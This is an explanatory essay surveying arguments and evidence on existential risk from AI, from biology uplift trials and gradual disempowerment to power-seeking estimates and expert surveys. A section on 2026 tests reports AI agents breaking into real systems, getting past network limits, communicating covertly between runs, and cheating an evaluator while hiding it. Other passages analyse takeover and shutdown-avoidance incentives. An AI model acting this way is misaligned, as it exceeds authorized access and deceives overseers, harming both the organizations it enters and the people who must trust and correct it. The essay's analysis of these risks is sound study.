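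Engineered disease is the only route for which researchers have run experiments with human participants to measure how much AI helps. By early 2025, AI models were beating experts on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the researchers who then tested AI's help in a laboratory.

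*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes that trial, which took place in the summer of 2025. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet and leading AI models or the internet alone. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five tasks that together resemble the laboratory work of making a virus. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

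AI made no significant difference to how many people finished. The trial's abstract gives completion rates of 5.2 percent with AI and 6.6 percent without it, or about four people and five people. With numbers this small, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if ten people had finished with AI and five without, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also reports that the group with AI did better on 16 of 17 smaller measures. That suggests some benefit, but the 17 results aren't independent, because they come from the same people.

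*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found a much larger effect on work that people can do at a computer. Novices answered eight sets of difficult biology questions, with up to 13 hours for some tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. Nearly 90 percent of participants also said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble when they looked for sensitive information.

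The two results are consistent if a beginner's main obstacle is manual skill, because someone can get a perfect explanation of a procedure from a model and still spoil the sample. The models working alone often outperformed the novices using them, so the novices also weren't getting the most out of the models. People may get better at using them, and the models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old.

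These experiments don't measure the risk of extinction, and they wouldn't even if they had found a far larger effect. If AI doubled the number of people able to make a dangerous virus, very few of them would want to use it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did want to kill everyone except its own members, and it had money and trained scientists, but its attacks in the 1990s killed fewer than 30 people. To cause extinction, a virus released by such a group would still have to spread despite quarantines and vaccines, and then reach the people who had isolated themselves. The experiments do provide evidence about how many people could start a major disaster. Even for that, it may matter more how much AI helps trained biologists, who already have the practical skill, and trials with novices can't measure this.

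The failure of most novices in the laboratory is therefore reassuring about amateurs using 2025 models, but it offers little reassurance about other risks. An AI that met RAND's four requirements would not rely on a novice to do the laboratory work.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control over AI without a takeover, a sudden jump in capability or any AI system that seeks power. People usually picture loss of control as a sudden takeover.

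"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. A café sells coffee that its customers like because the customers have money, and they have money because somebody needs their work. Pay for labour has long made up about 60 percent of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70 percent. If AI did the work more cheaply, the wages would stop, and businesses would have much less reason to produce what people want.

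Governments depend on people in a similar way, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Some states that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can ignore them more easily. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies could end up in the same position. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which has limited what even dictators dare to order. That limit would disappear if machines replaced the soldiers.

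Culture is protected from harmful beliefs because a belief that ruins the people who hold it eventually has no followers left. If AI systems wrote most of what people read, and increasingly wrote for each other, a harmful idea could keep spreading after it stopped benefiting anyone.

This outcome could happen without anyone wanting it, because the competitive pressure that Cade described in 1966 applies to companies as well as nations. Students stop training for work that AI may soon take over, which gives employers even more reason to use AI. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete, so years of rising wages would be poor evidence that the transition was going well.

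Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. If the economy grows twentyfold while the share of income that people control falls from 100% to 10%, people become twice as rich, but AI systems direct the other 90% of spending. This is relative disempowerment, and many people might not mind it. But if AI systems then bid up the price of land and energy fivefold, people who spend most of their income on housing, heating and food would be poorer than when they started. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford what they need to survive, and humanity could go extinct without being attacked.

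Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI to pay everyone an income, people would depend entirely on a state that no longer depended on them. They don't claim that this remedy must fail, but they say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, and that making each AI system obey its developers would not be enough.

If AI systems obey their owners, power passes from most people to a few, which may be terrible but still leaves human beings in control. Kulveit and colleagues expect the owners to lose control too, because AI systems will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise them, and an owner who keeps overruling them will fall behind one who doesn't. This is plausible for a trading firm, which can lose its business to a competitor within weeks. It is less plausible for a government or a company with a secure lead,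 which can move slowly without being overtaken.

Whether the loss would be permanent is also uncertain. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who hand over decisions aren't necessarily disempowered for good, since they may keep the right to take those decisions back and institutions that can do so. Unpopular governments have often fallen when officials and soldiers stopped cooperating. A state that has automated its army and police depends less on that cooperation, so the argument for permanence is much stronger there than in a state that has automated only its tax office.

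### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways a catastrophe could happen. In the decisive version, a superintelligence abruptly causes extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In the accumulative version, many smaller harms from many AI systems wear down society's ability to cope, until it collapses after an event it could once have survived. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where no single emission matters much.

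Her example is set in 2040, when faked videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust each other can't organize a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier problems could have destroyed civilization by itself, but together they have left it unable to recover from the blackout.

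Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a visible collapse, while the one Kulveit and colleagues describe could unfold in peace and growing wealth. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a scenario with features of both, a gradual loss of control in which AI displaces workers until they can't afford to survive. It suggests that much of the prevention would have to come after AI systems are in use, through managing their place in society and making sure that people's needs are met.

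Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before and humanity has carried on. She answers that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilization, and that COVID-19 grew from a local outbreak into a global emergency. This is a good reason to think that trouble would spread, but it doesn't show that recovery would fail, and the world did recover from COVID-19. Her scenario makes a disaster on the scale of the first two thresholds quite believable, but she gives much less support for the claim that people could never rebuild.

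One complaint is that so many interacting harms are impossible to predict. She replies that real societies are complicated, and that regulators could look for warning signs as they do in banking. The two kinds of risk would then call for different safeguards. International control over the most advanced AI addresses a decisive catastrophe, while an accumulative one needs many regulators who watch their own sectors and share what they find.

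### Whether people would resist in time

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition, and that their feedback loops only make matters worse. In practice people resist, as when English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. The people whose jobs AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may organize better than weavers could. Countries also differ in their laws and politics, so a truly global disempowerment would require Europe, China and the United States each to fail in a different way.

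Jedlička is right that a smooth slide into disempowerment is unlikely. But the machine-breakers lost, and he concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Resistance also relies on people being needed. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of dependence to vanish. People would therefore have the most power to resist early on, when AI was making many of them richer, and the least once they had clear reasons to resist. Conflict could also be dangerous in itself. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that begins because people expect advanced AI, before the technology arrives.

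A related hope is that smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one. Fear of nuclear war helped reduce the world's stockpile from more than 70,000 warheads at its peak in the 1980s to about 12,500 now, without such a war happening first. But such progress can stall, and relations between the nuclear powers have worsened again.

Early disasters would protect against some kinds of risk more than others. They would help most against Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, which consists of smaller disasters and so gives plenty of warning, unless each disaster also reduces the trust and money needed to respond. They would help less against a decisive catastrophe, especially if AI research sped up so much that the first serious failure came from a system already too powerful to stop. They might not help at all against gradual disempowerment, because each change, such as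 a cheaper service, a faster court or a safer street, would look like an improvement, and no disaster would mark the point when people could no longer reverse these changes.

The remaining defence is that people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. Researchers have used the survival record of the genus *Homo* to estimate that natural hazards have less than a one in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year, or less than about one in 8,700 per century. That record covers hazards such as volcanoes and asteroids, which don't search for survivors as an AI might. It also comes from people who could mostly feed themselves, whereas a modern city depends on food and electricity from far away.

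Even so, dispersal is a strong defence against extinction, and the main reason RAND found the task so difficult, but it offers almost no defence against disempowerment. People on a remote island might escape an epidemic and carry on the species, but they would have no say over who, or what, governed the rest of the world.

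## Why a powerful AI might or might not act against people

An AI system able to disempower humanity would still need a reason to do so. The reason could come from the system's own goals or from the people who give it orders. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to estimate the probability that an AI's own goals would lead it to disempower humanity. It divides the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all six hold.

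The systems he had in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or hacking. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power would let them do.

| Premise | Probability | Running product | Running product if the first premise is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 100% |
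| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 32% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 21% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
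| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 7.9% |

The result is about 5 percent. After the events of 2026, 65 percent looks low for the first premise, but raising it to 100 percent increases the result only to about 8 percent. Most of the uncertainty in this model comes from the premises other than the arrival of capable systems.

The fifth premise also depends partly on capability, because the systems might or might not be able to overpower people trying to stop them. Setting that premise to 100 percent as well gives a probability of about 20 percent. Someone could therefore accept the whole capability premise, keep Carlsmith's other numbers and still think this kind of catastrophe probably won't happen by 2070.

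Carlsmith gave his lowest probabilities to the third and fifth premises. He thought that training strongly against any visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that only a system with a fairly specific set of motives would hide its aims until after its release. He also thought that $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, fell very far short of the loss of all human power.

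In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He had never treated the numbers as exact. Optimistic and pessimistic values for the premises had given results from about 1 to 40 percent, and his own best guess had moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood.

Some critics think that multiplying premises in this way makes the estimate too low. People hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so each additional one lowers the product. They may also fail to imagine how bad things would look by the time the earlier premises had come true. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, for example if somebody without any strong incentive built a dangerous system out of curiosity. Carlsmith acknowledged these points and tried a version with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent. The result was also about 5 percent, though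 he admitted he was already used to the original numbers.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a forum post, also objects to how the argument is framed. Carlsmith asks what would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but one could instead ask what would have to go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that also takes several steps, the same reluctance to call any step nearly certain would raise the estimate of risk.

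### Whether intelligence brings good goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis counters an easy objection to Carlsmith's third premise, that very intelligent systems would naturally come to want what is good. Carlsmith gives the example of a program designed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing. It would not start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, even if it learned exactly what people mean by "good".

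The orthogonality thesis implies that a highly intelligent AI could have bad goals, but it gives no reason to expect that one will. If the thesis is true, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals. The two might still tend to go together in the systems people build, since developers choose how to train them.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that the case for existential risk uses two different notions of intelligence. When people argue that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, the ability to think well about anything, which should include whether a goal is worth pursuing. When they argue that intelligence can serve any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at finding the means to a given end. The two claims may therefore not apply to the same machine, because a machine with general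 intelligence might give up a foolish goal, while one that couldn't question its goals might not be intelligent enough to escape control. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites Müller and Cannon's paper as a rare scholarly work on the sceptical side.

One reply is that a system can think about its goal without having any motive to change it. A fraudster may understand moral philosophy and still defraud people. An AI also does not need every kind of intelligence to be dangerous. Carlsmith defines the systems he discusses by their skill at particular tasks, and an AI that was superb at hacking, strategy and persuasion could gain power even if it never reflected on its goal. The objection does count against the common assumption that a superintelligence's goals would stay fixed, but nobody knows whether revised goals would be better for people.

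### Why different goals might lead to power

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to seek resources, influence and its own survival. An AI with the goal of curing malaria and one with the goal of filling the world with paperclips would both do better with more money and computing power, and both would fail if someone switched them off. If the thesis is right, an AI could be dangerous even if its developer didn't give it a hostile goal.

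Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examined this question mathematically. He modelled an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events to one of several outcomes. The agent gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1 and always takes the branch with the highest expected value. To represent complete ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney drew these values at random, without favouring any outcome. He measured the power a branch gives the agent by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for them, that the agent can still bring about.

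On this definition, agents tend to seek power. A random agent is more likely to take a branch that offers everything another does and something more. If a branch widens the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or energy might, any agent that cares at all which outcome occurs will take it. Survival usually widens the options too, because an agent that still exists can choose between acting and doing nothing, which a destroyed agent cannot.

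The result is much less informative when a choice involves giving something up, as most real choices do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Branch A lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Branch B lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with any outcome but one prefers A, because A guarantees it a good outcome and B gives it only a 5/6 chance of one. If the agent wants a single outcome, it prefers B, which raises its chance from 1/3 to 1/2. Nobody can say which branch an agent will probably take without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney proved that no way of ranking all possible situations by power would solve this problem.

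The exception is absolute or nearly absolute power, which would let an agent bring about whatever it wanted. Nearly every agent would like this power, but whether an agent tries to get it depends on its chance of success and on what it would otherwise receive. Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent and failure is worth 0. If it expects 0.9 from cooperating with people, it should try only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. If it expects only 0.2, a chance of 21 percent is enough. How people treat AI systems could therefore matter, since a system that expects its developers to delete it next month has little to lose by trying.

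On Tarsney's argument, an AI's motive to seek power depends partly on whether it could gain a decisive lead. A system that could realistically take over the world would have a strong reason to consider it. In a world of many rival powers, where seeking power is risky and has serious downsides, Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what AI systems will do. He also does not claim that the goals of real systems will be anything like random, and he allows that their values may make them disinclined to seek power.

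### How much power an AI would want

An AI could want some power without wanting so much that people lose theirs. Svarc points out in *Defending Alignment* that a parent needs money and influence to look after a child, but doesn't therefore want ever more of both. Countries have had conflicting goals for centuries, and most conflicts have not ended with one country wiping out the other. The argument for catastrophe needs a stronger claim than instrumental convergence, namely that for a wide range of plausible goals, the system's best option after weighing everything else it cared about would be to seek power even if doing so destroyed humanity.

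Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, the philosophers Svarc was criticizing, reply that countries hold back partly because they fear each other, which requires them to be roughly comparable in strength. People might have no way to deter a vastly more powerful AI. This weakens the comparison with countries but leaves open what such an AI would want.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, think that whether a powerful AI would act against people depends on whether its goals have a natural end. Having fun tonight requires few resources, but producing as much pleasure as possible could use every resource there is. Developers have commercial reasons to build systems with open-ended goals, because a company that uses an AI to increase its profits doesn't want it to stop at a certain amount. A system that could do many things at once also wouldn't have to choose between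 working on its goal and gathering power.

Future AI might have no single goal and act from a set of habits that training has strengthened. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that any system worth calling AGI could probably plan, and so would recognize that power is useful. Even a system that couldn't plan might have learned to take resources or avoid control, if doing so had helped it during training.

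Svarc is right that instrumental convergence alone doesn't lead to catastrophe. The replies show how it could if an AI has open-ended goals, faces little resistance and has no strong aversion to harming people. Philosophical argument can't settle whether future systems will fit that description, because that depends on how developers train them.

### What happened in the tests of 2026

Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into real computer systems outside the tests. The agents, which were in internal training and cybersecurity tests, got into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also got around limits on their network access, exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No person directed the individual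 steps.

Engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. During this period, OpenAI erased the agents' message board and rebuilt a service they used. Within days of the tests restarting, the agents had set up another board.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, published a brief on the incident on 21 September. The panel called it an early warning of one way people could lose control of AI. OpenAI had stopped its agents, but the panel concluded that this offers no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

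After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and entered the working systems of real organizations without authorization.

Pursuing a task recklessly is different from making a bid for power. A courier who runs red lights to deliver a parcel on time is dangerous, but goes home once the parcel has arrived. A system making a bid for power would take more access than its task required, keep it afterwards and resist anyone who tried to take it back. Carlsmith draws a similar contrast with ordinary accidents such as radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to prevent the cleanup.

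A break-in by itself may be only reckless if the system broke in to finish its task. Some of what OpenAI's agents did is harder to classify, because they concealed misconduct and restored a lost means of communication, which instrumental convergence would predict. The agents may still have done both only to succeed at the tests, and nothing in the account suggests that they wanted power over people.

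That is only moderately reassuring, because a reckless system with much greater abilities could do enormous damage without seeking power. Tarsney's analysis also implies that an agent has the strongest reason to seek power when it has a good chance of getting nearly all of it. None of the models in these tests had such a chance, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a system with that chance would do.

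The incidents also bear on Carlsmith's fourth premise, to which he gave a probability of only 65 percent, partly because he expected smaller failures to come first and prompt people to act. Such failures have now started to happen, with damage far below $1 trillion, and they did lead Anthropic to check its own records. But OpenAI took about two months to understand what its engineers had seen, and a more capable system might do much more in that time.

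### Misuse by the people in control

Carlsmith's estimate leaves out misuse, which can make a powerful AI dangerous even if it has no harmful goals of its own. A dictator couldn't rely on a misaligned system to carry out a plan to seize power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that aligning AI could remove one danger but create another, because a system that reliably does what its users want will also do so for users who want something terrible. A few people who controlled such a system might have more power than any earlier technology has given anyone, and if many people had access to it, any of them could try to subjugate the rest.

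AI may also need less capability to be dangerous when people misuse it than when it seeks power on its own. An AI acting alone would have to obtain money, legal authority and people willing to do physical work. A government already has all of these and would need AI only for what it lacks, such as enough loyal officials to watch every citizen. But people who seize power usually want subjects to rule, so misuse is more likely to lead to lasting tyranny than to extinction.

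Fear of misuse can make misalignment more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider the possibility that the first country to build a superintelligence could dominate all others. If the United States and China both believe this, each has a reason to build one first and to spend less time on safety. One of them would lose the race, the rivalry could start a war, and both could lose control of their systems. The paper also reports doubts that such a lead would be decisive. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect a country's nuclear weapons, and other analysts expect spies to steal any advantage quickly. But governments could still start a race if they believe the lead would be decisive, even if they are wrong.

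Developers can reduce the conflict between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse by training a system to refuse harmful requests, restricting who may use it and monitoring what people do with it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that alignment doesn't have to increase the risk of misuse, but they think many current methods probably do. Refusals offer more protection against customers than against the company or government that controls the training, which can remove them.

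### Ways in which humanity survives

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, reverse the usual question and ask how humanity could survive the next few thousand years. They count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive. They describe four ways to avoid all of these:

| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty |
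|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough | AI keeps improving, and even a large number of human-level systems could be dangerous |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Every company and country gains by continuing while the others stop |
| Alignment | Destroying humanity would not serve the goals of powerful AI | AI and people may compete for resources and control |
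| Oversight | People detect and disable any system that aims to destroy them | Safeguards have to work almost perfectly for a very long time |

The alignment story requires only that a powerful AI pose no threat to people, which is less than most alignment researchers want. An AI whose only goal was to do pure mathematics, or one that left to explore space, would meet this requirement. But it would be of no use to its developers, who would then build another.

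Whether humanity bans the research may depend on accidents. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safeguard stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody halts the research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the safeguard and destroys humanity. They suggest that people should be ready to press for a ban when an accident occurs, not that anyone should cause or allow one. But accidents don't reliably lead to bans. Cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal. The break-ins of 2026 were far smaller than the loss of a city. That September, the heads of the leading AI companies said that progress was too fast but that none of them could slow down alone.

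Oversight has to last, and small risks add up. If safeguards had a one in a thousand chance of failing disastrously each year, humanity would have only a 37 percent chance of avoiding disaster for a thousand years. AI could help improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect the yearly risk to fluctuate rather than keep falling, because new abilities will sometimes arrive before anyone knows how to control them.

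"AI Survival Stories" estimates the risk by multiplying the chances that each of its four stories fails, given that the earlier ones failed. If each story has a 50 percent chance of success, the risk of destruction is 6.25 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance, the risk is about 66 percent, and at 90 percent it is one in ten thousand. The progress described earlier makes a technical plateau implausible. Removing that story from the 50 percent case doubles the risk to 12.5 percent, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about what people and AI systems do once the technology exists. The estimate depends strongly on its inputs, which nobody can reliably measure.

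The philosopher Leonard Dung suggested that humanity might also survive if there are many superhuman systems and the aligned ones restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth survival story. In a simple version, each system has an even chance of being aligned. If there is only one system, humanity has a 50 percent chance of survival. If there are many and they bargain peacefully, the aligned ones get about half of the world's resources, which is probably enough for people to live on. But the systems might fight, and the misaligned ones might be stronger if making a system safe also makes it less capable.

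Cappelen and colleagues agree that their method tends to give an upper limit on the risk, because there may be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Carlsmith's method tends to give a lower limit, since catastrophes can happen in ways that his premises don't cover. The two results aren't lower and upper limits on the same risk, because Carlsmith's estimate covers misaligned AI up to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues include misuse and look thousands of years ahead.

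## What researchers and forecasters believe

Carlsmith reached his 5 percent estimate by multiplying the chances of separate steps. Most published estimates instead come from asking people for a number, and the answers range from well under 1 percent to 95 percent. Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI, and the rest comes from differences in who answered and how the organizers worded the question.

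The table lists the main surveys. Every result except the one from 2024 is a median, so half the group gave a higher number and half a lower one. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions.

| Who answered | When | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
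| 2,778 authors of AI papers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| Over 4,000 AI researchers | June and July 2024 | The one thing that most worries them about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
| 59 leaders in AI safety | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| A panel of AI experts | May and June 2026 | By 2100, AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 10% if AI progress is rapid, 2% if it is slow |

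### The 2023 survey of AI authors

Figures quoted for what "AI researchers" think about extinction usually come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they questioned people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Each respondent answered two questions about very bad outcomes. In one, respondents had to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100 percent probability among five outcomes for humanity. The median for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 5 percent. The mean was 9 percent, because a minority gave much larger numbers.

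The other question asked directly about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It had three versions, randomly assigned to different respondents. Two versions asked for the probability that future AI advances in general would cause such an outcome, and the median answer to each was 5 percent. The third asked for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause it, and the median answer was 10 percent.

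Respondents gave a 10 percent chance that AI would end humanity through a loss of control, but only a 5 percent chance that it would do so by any route. These estimates are inconsistent because the second outcome includes the first. No individual contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version of the question, but the more specific description seems to have made the outcome feel more likely. The difference between the estimates therefore reflects how people answer such questions more than it reflects anything about AI.

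Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance that machines could do every occupation until 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Respondents who were asked to name a year for a given probability also expected machines to outperform people at every task within 17 years, while those who were asked for the probability by a given year gave answers that implied 34 years.

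Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thinks the survey's framing favours alarm. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that some questions made respondents assume a technology that many researchers don't take for granted. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that four different wordings produced similar results. This answers part of Dietterich's objection, since the questions that asked directly about extinction didn't require that assumption, and their medians were no lower. But all four wordings raised extinction with people who might not otherwise have thought about it. Consistent answers can also be poorly founded, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

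Between 2022 and 2023, surveyed researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner, but they did not come to think extremely bad outcomes were more likely. The median probability they gave such outcomes was 5 percent in both years, as it had been in 2016. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys, and the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Over the same period, the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent.

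One reason may be that many of them doubted the last step in the argument, that something would direct AI's power against people. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only one that the median respondent considered less likely than not. And 55 percent thought that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Still, 70 percent wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

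### Two surveys from 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same group of experts about AI every few months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They did this for two scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

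| Progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel both explained the difference by saying that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed mainly about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective measures before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

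The figure of 10 percent applies only if progress is rapid, so an overall estimate also needs the chance of each scenario. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23 percent chance and slow progress 28 percent, which leaves 49 percent for something in between. If the risk in the middle case is about 5 percent, the overall risk is

0.23 × 10% + 0.49 × 5% + 0.28 × 2% = 5.3%.

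This is only a rough calculation. The middle value is a guess, and a reader of the announcement disputes the summary's interpretation of the panel's answers about the scenarios. Much has also happened since the panel gave those odds. Someone who now thinks rapid progress is nearly certain would get an estimate closer to 10 percent.

Because the definition is based on deaths, this forecast is also far from a measure of existential risk. The chance of sudden extinction must be lower than the panel's figure, and is probably much lower, but the figure doesn't include disempowerment. In a separate question about rapid progress, the experts gave about a 25 percent chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040. That would not meet the definition of a catastrophe, even if the new regimes used AI to make themselves permanent.

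Details like these can decide whether a forecast comes true. The panel gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute didn't count the suspension because Anthropic had already released both models.

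The organizers of an invitation-only conference on existential risk surveyed its attendees in February 2026. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14 to 50 percent, and all of them fell between 5 and 95 percent. Unlike the LEAP question, this one included disempowerment. It also didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war that ended civilization would count.

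Respondents didn't agree on what disempowerment meant. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't call a future disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no people were around. A single median therefore combines estimates of quite different outcomes.

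### How selection changes the result

People often go into AI safety because they already think the risk is high, which can raise the field's median estimate. Suppose that out of 1,000 AI researchers, 100 put the risk at 25 percent and 900 put it at 2 percent. Half of the first group and one in a hundred of the second move into safety work. The safety field then has 59 members, 50 of them from the first group. Its median estimate is 25 percent, compared with 2 percent for all 1,000 researchers, even though nobody has changed their mind or answered dishonestly.

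The conference may have added to this effect. One critic complained that the organizers had chosen guests partly for their outlook, and had circulated essays by influential members of the same community before some guests had answered the questions. An organizer replied that many guests had thought about the questions long before. Selection probably works in the other direction too, since someone who thinks AI has a one in four chance of ending humanity is less likely to take a job making it more powerful.

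A selected group can still be right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined forecasters, three quarters of whom gave extremely bad outcomes from AI more than a 10 percent chance, and half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The group's median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. By contrast, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who put the chance of extinction at only 0.38 percent, badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. They gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July.

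This is a good reason to trust the worried group more on how fast AI will improve. It is a much weaker reason to trust their estimates of catastrophe, which depend on how AI systems, companies and governments will behave. Someone who is excellent at predicting test scores may be no better than anyone else at predicting that behavior.

### What researchers worry about when nobody suggests an answer

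O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticize the 2023 survey for treating AI researchers as people with special knowledge of the future. In the summer of 2024, their team at University College London invited nearly 100,000 people who had written AI papers to take a survey that included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer, 3.4 percent named existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent).

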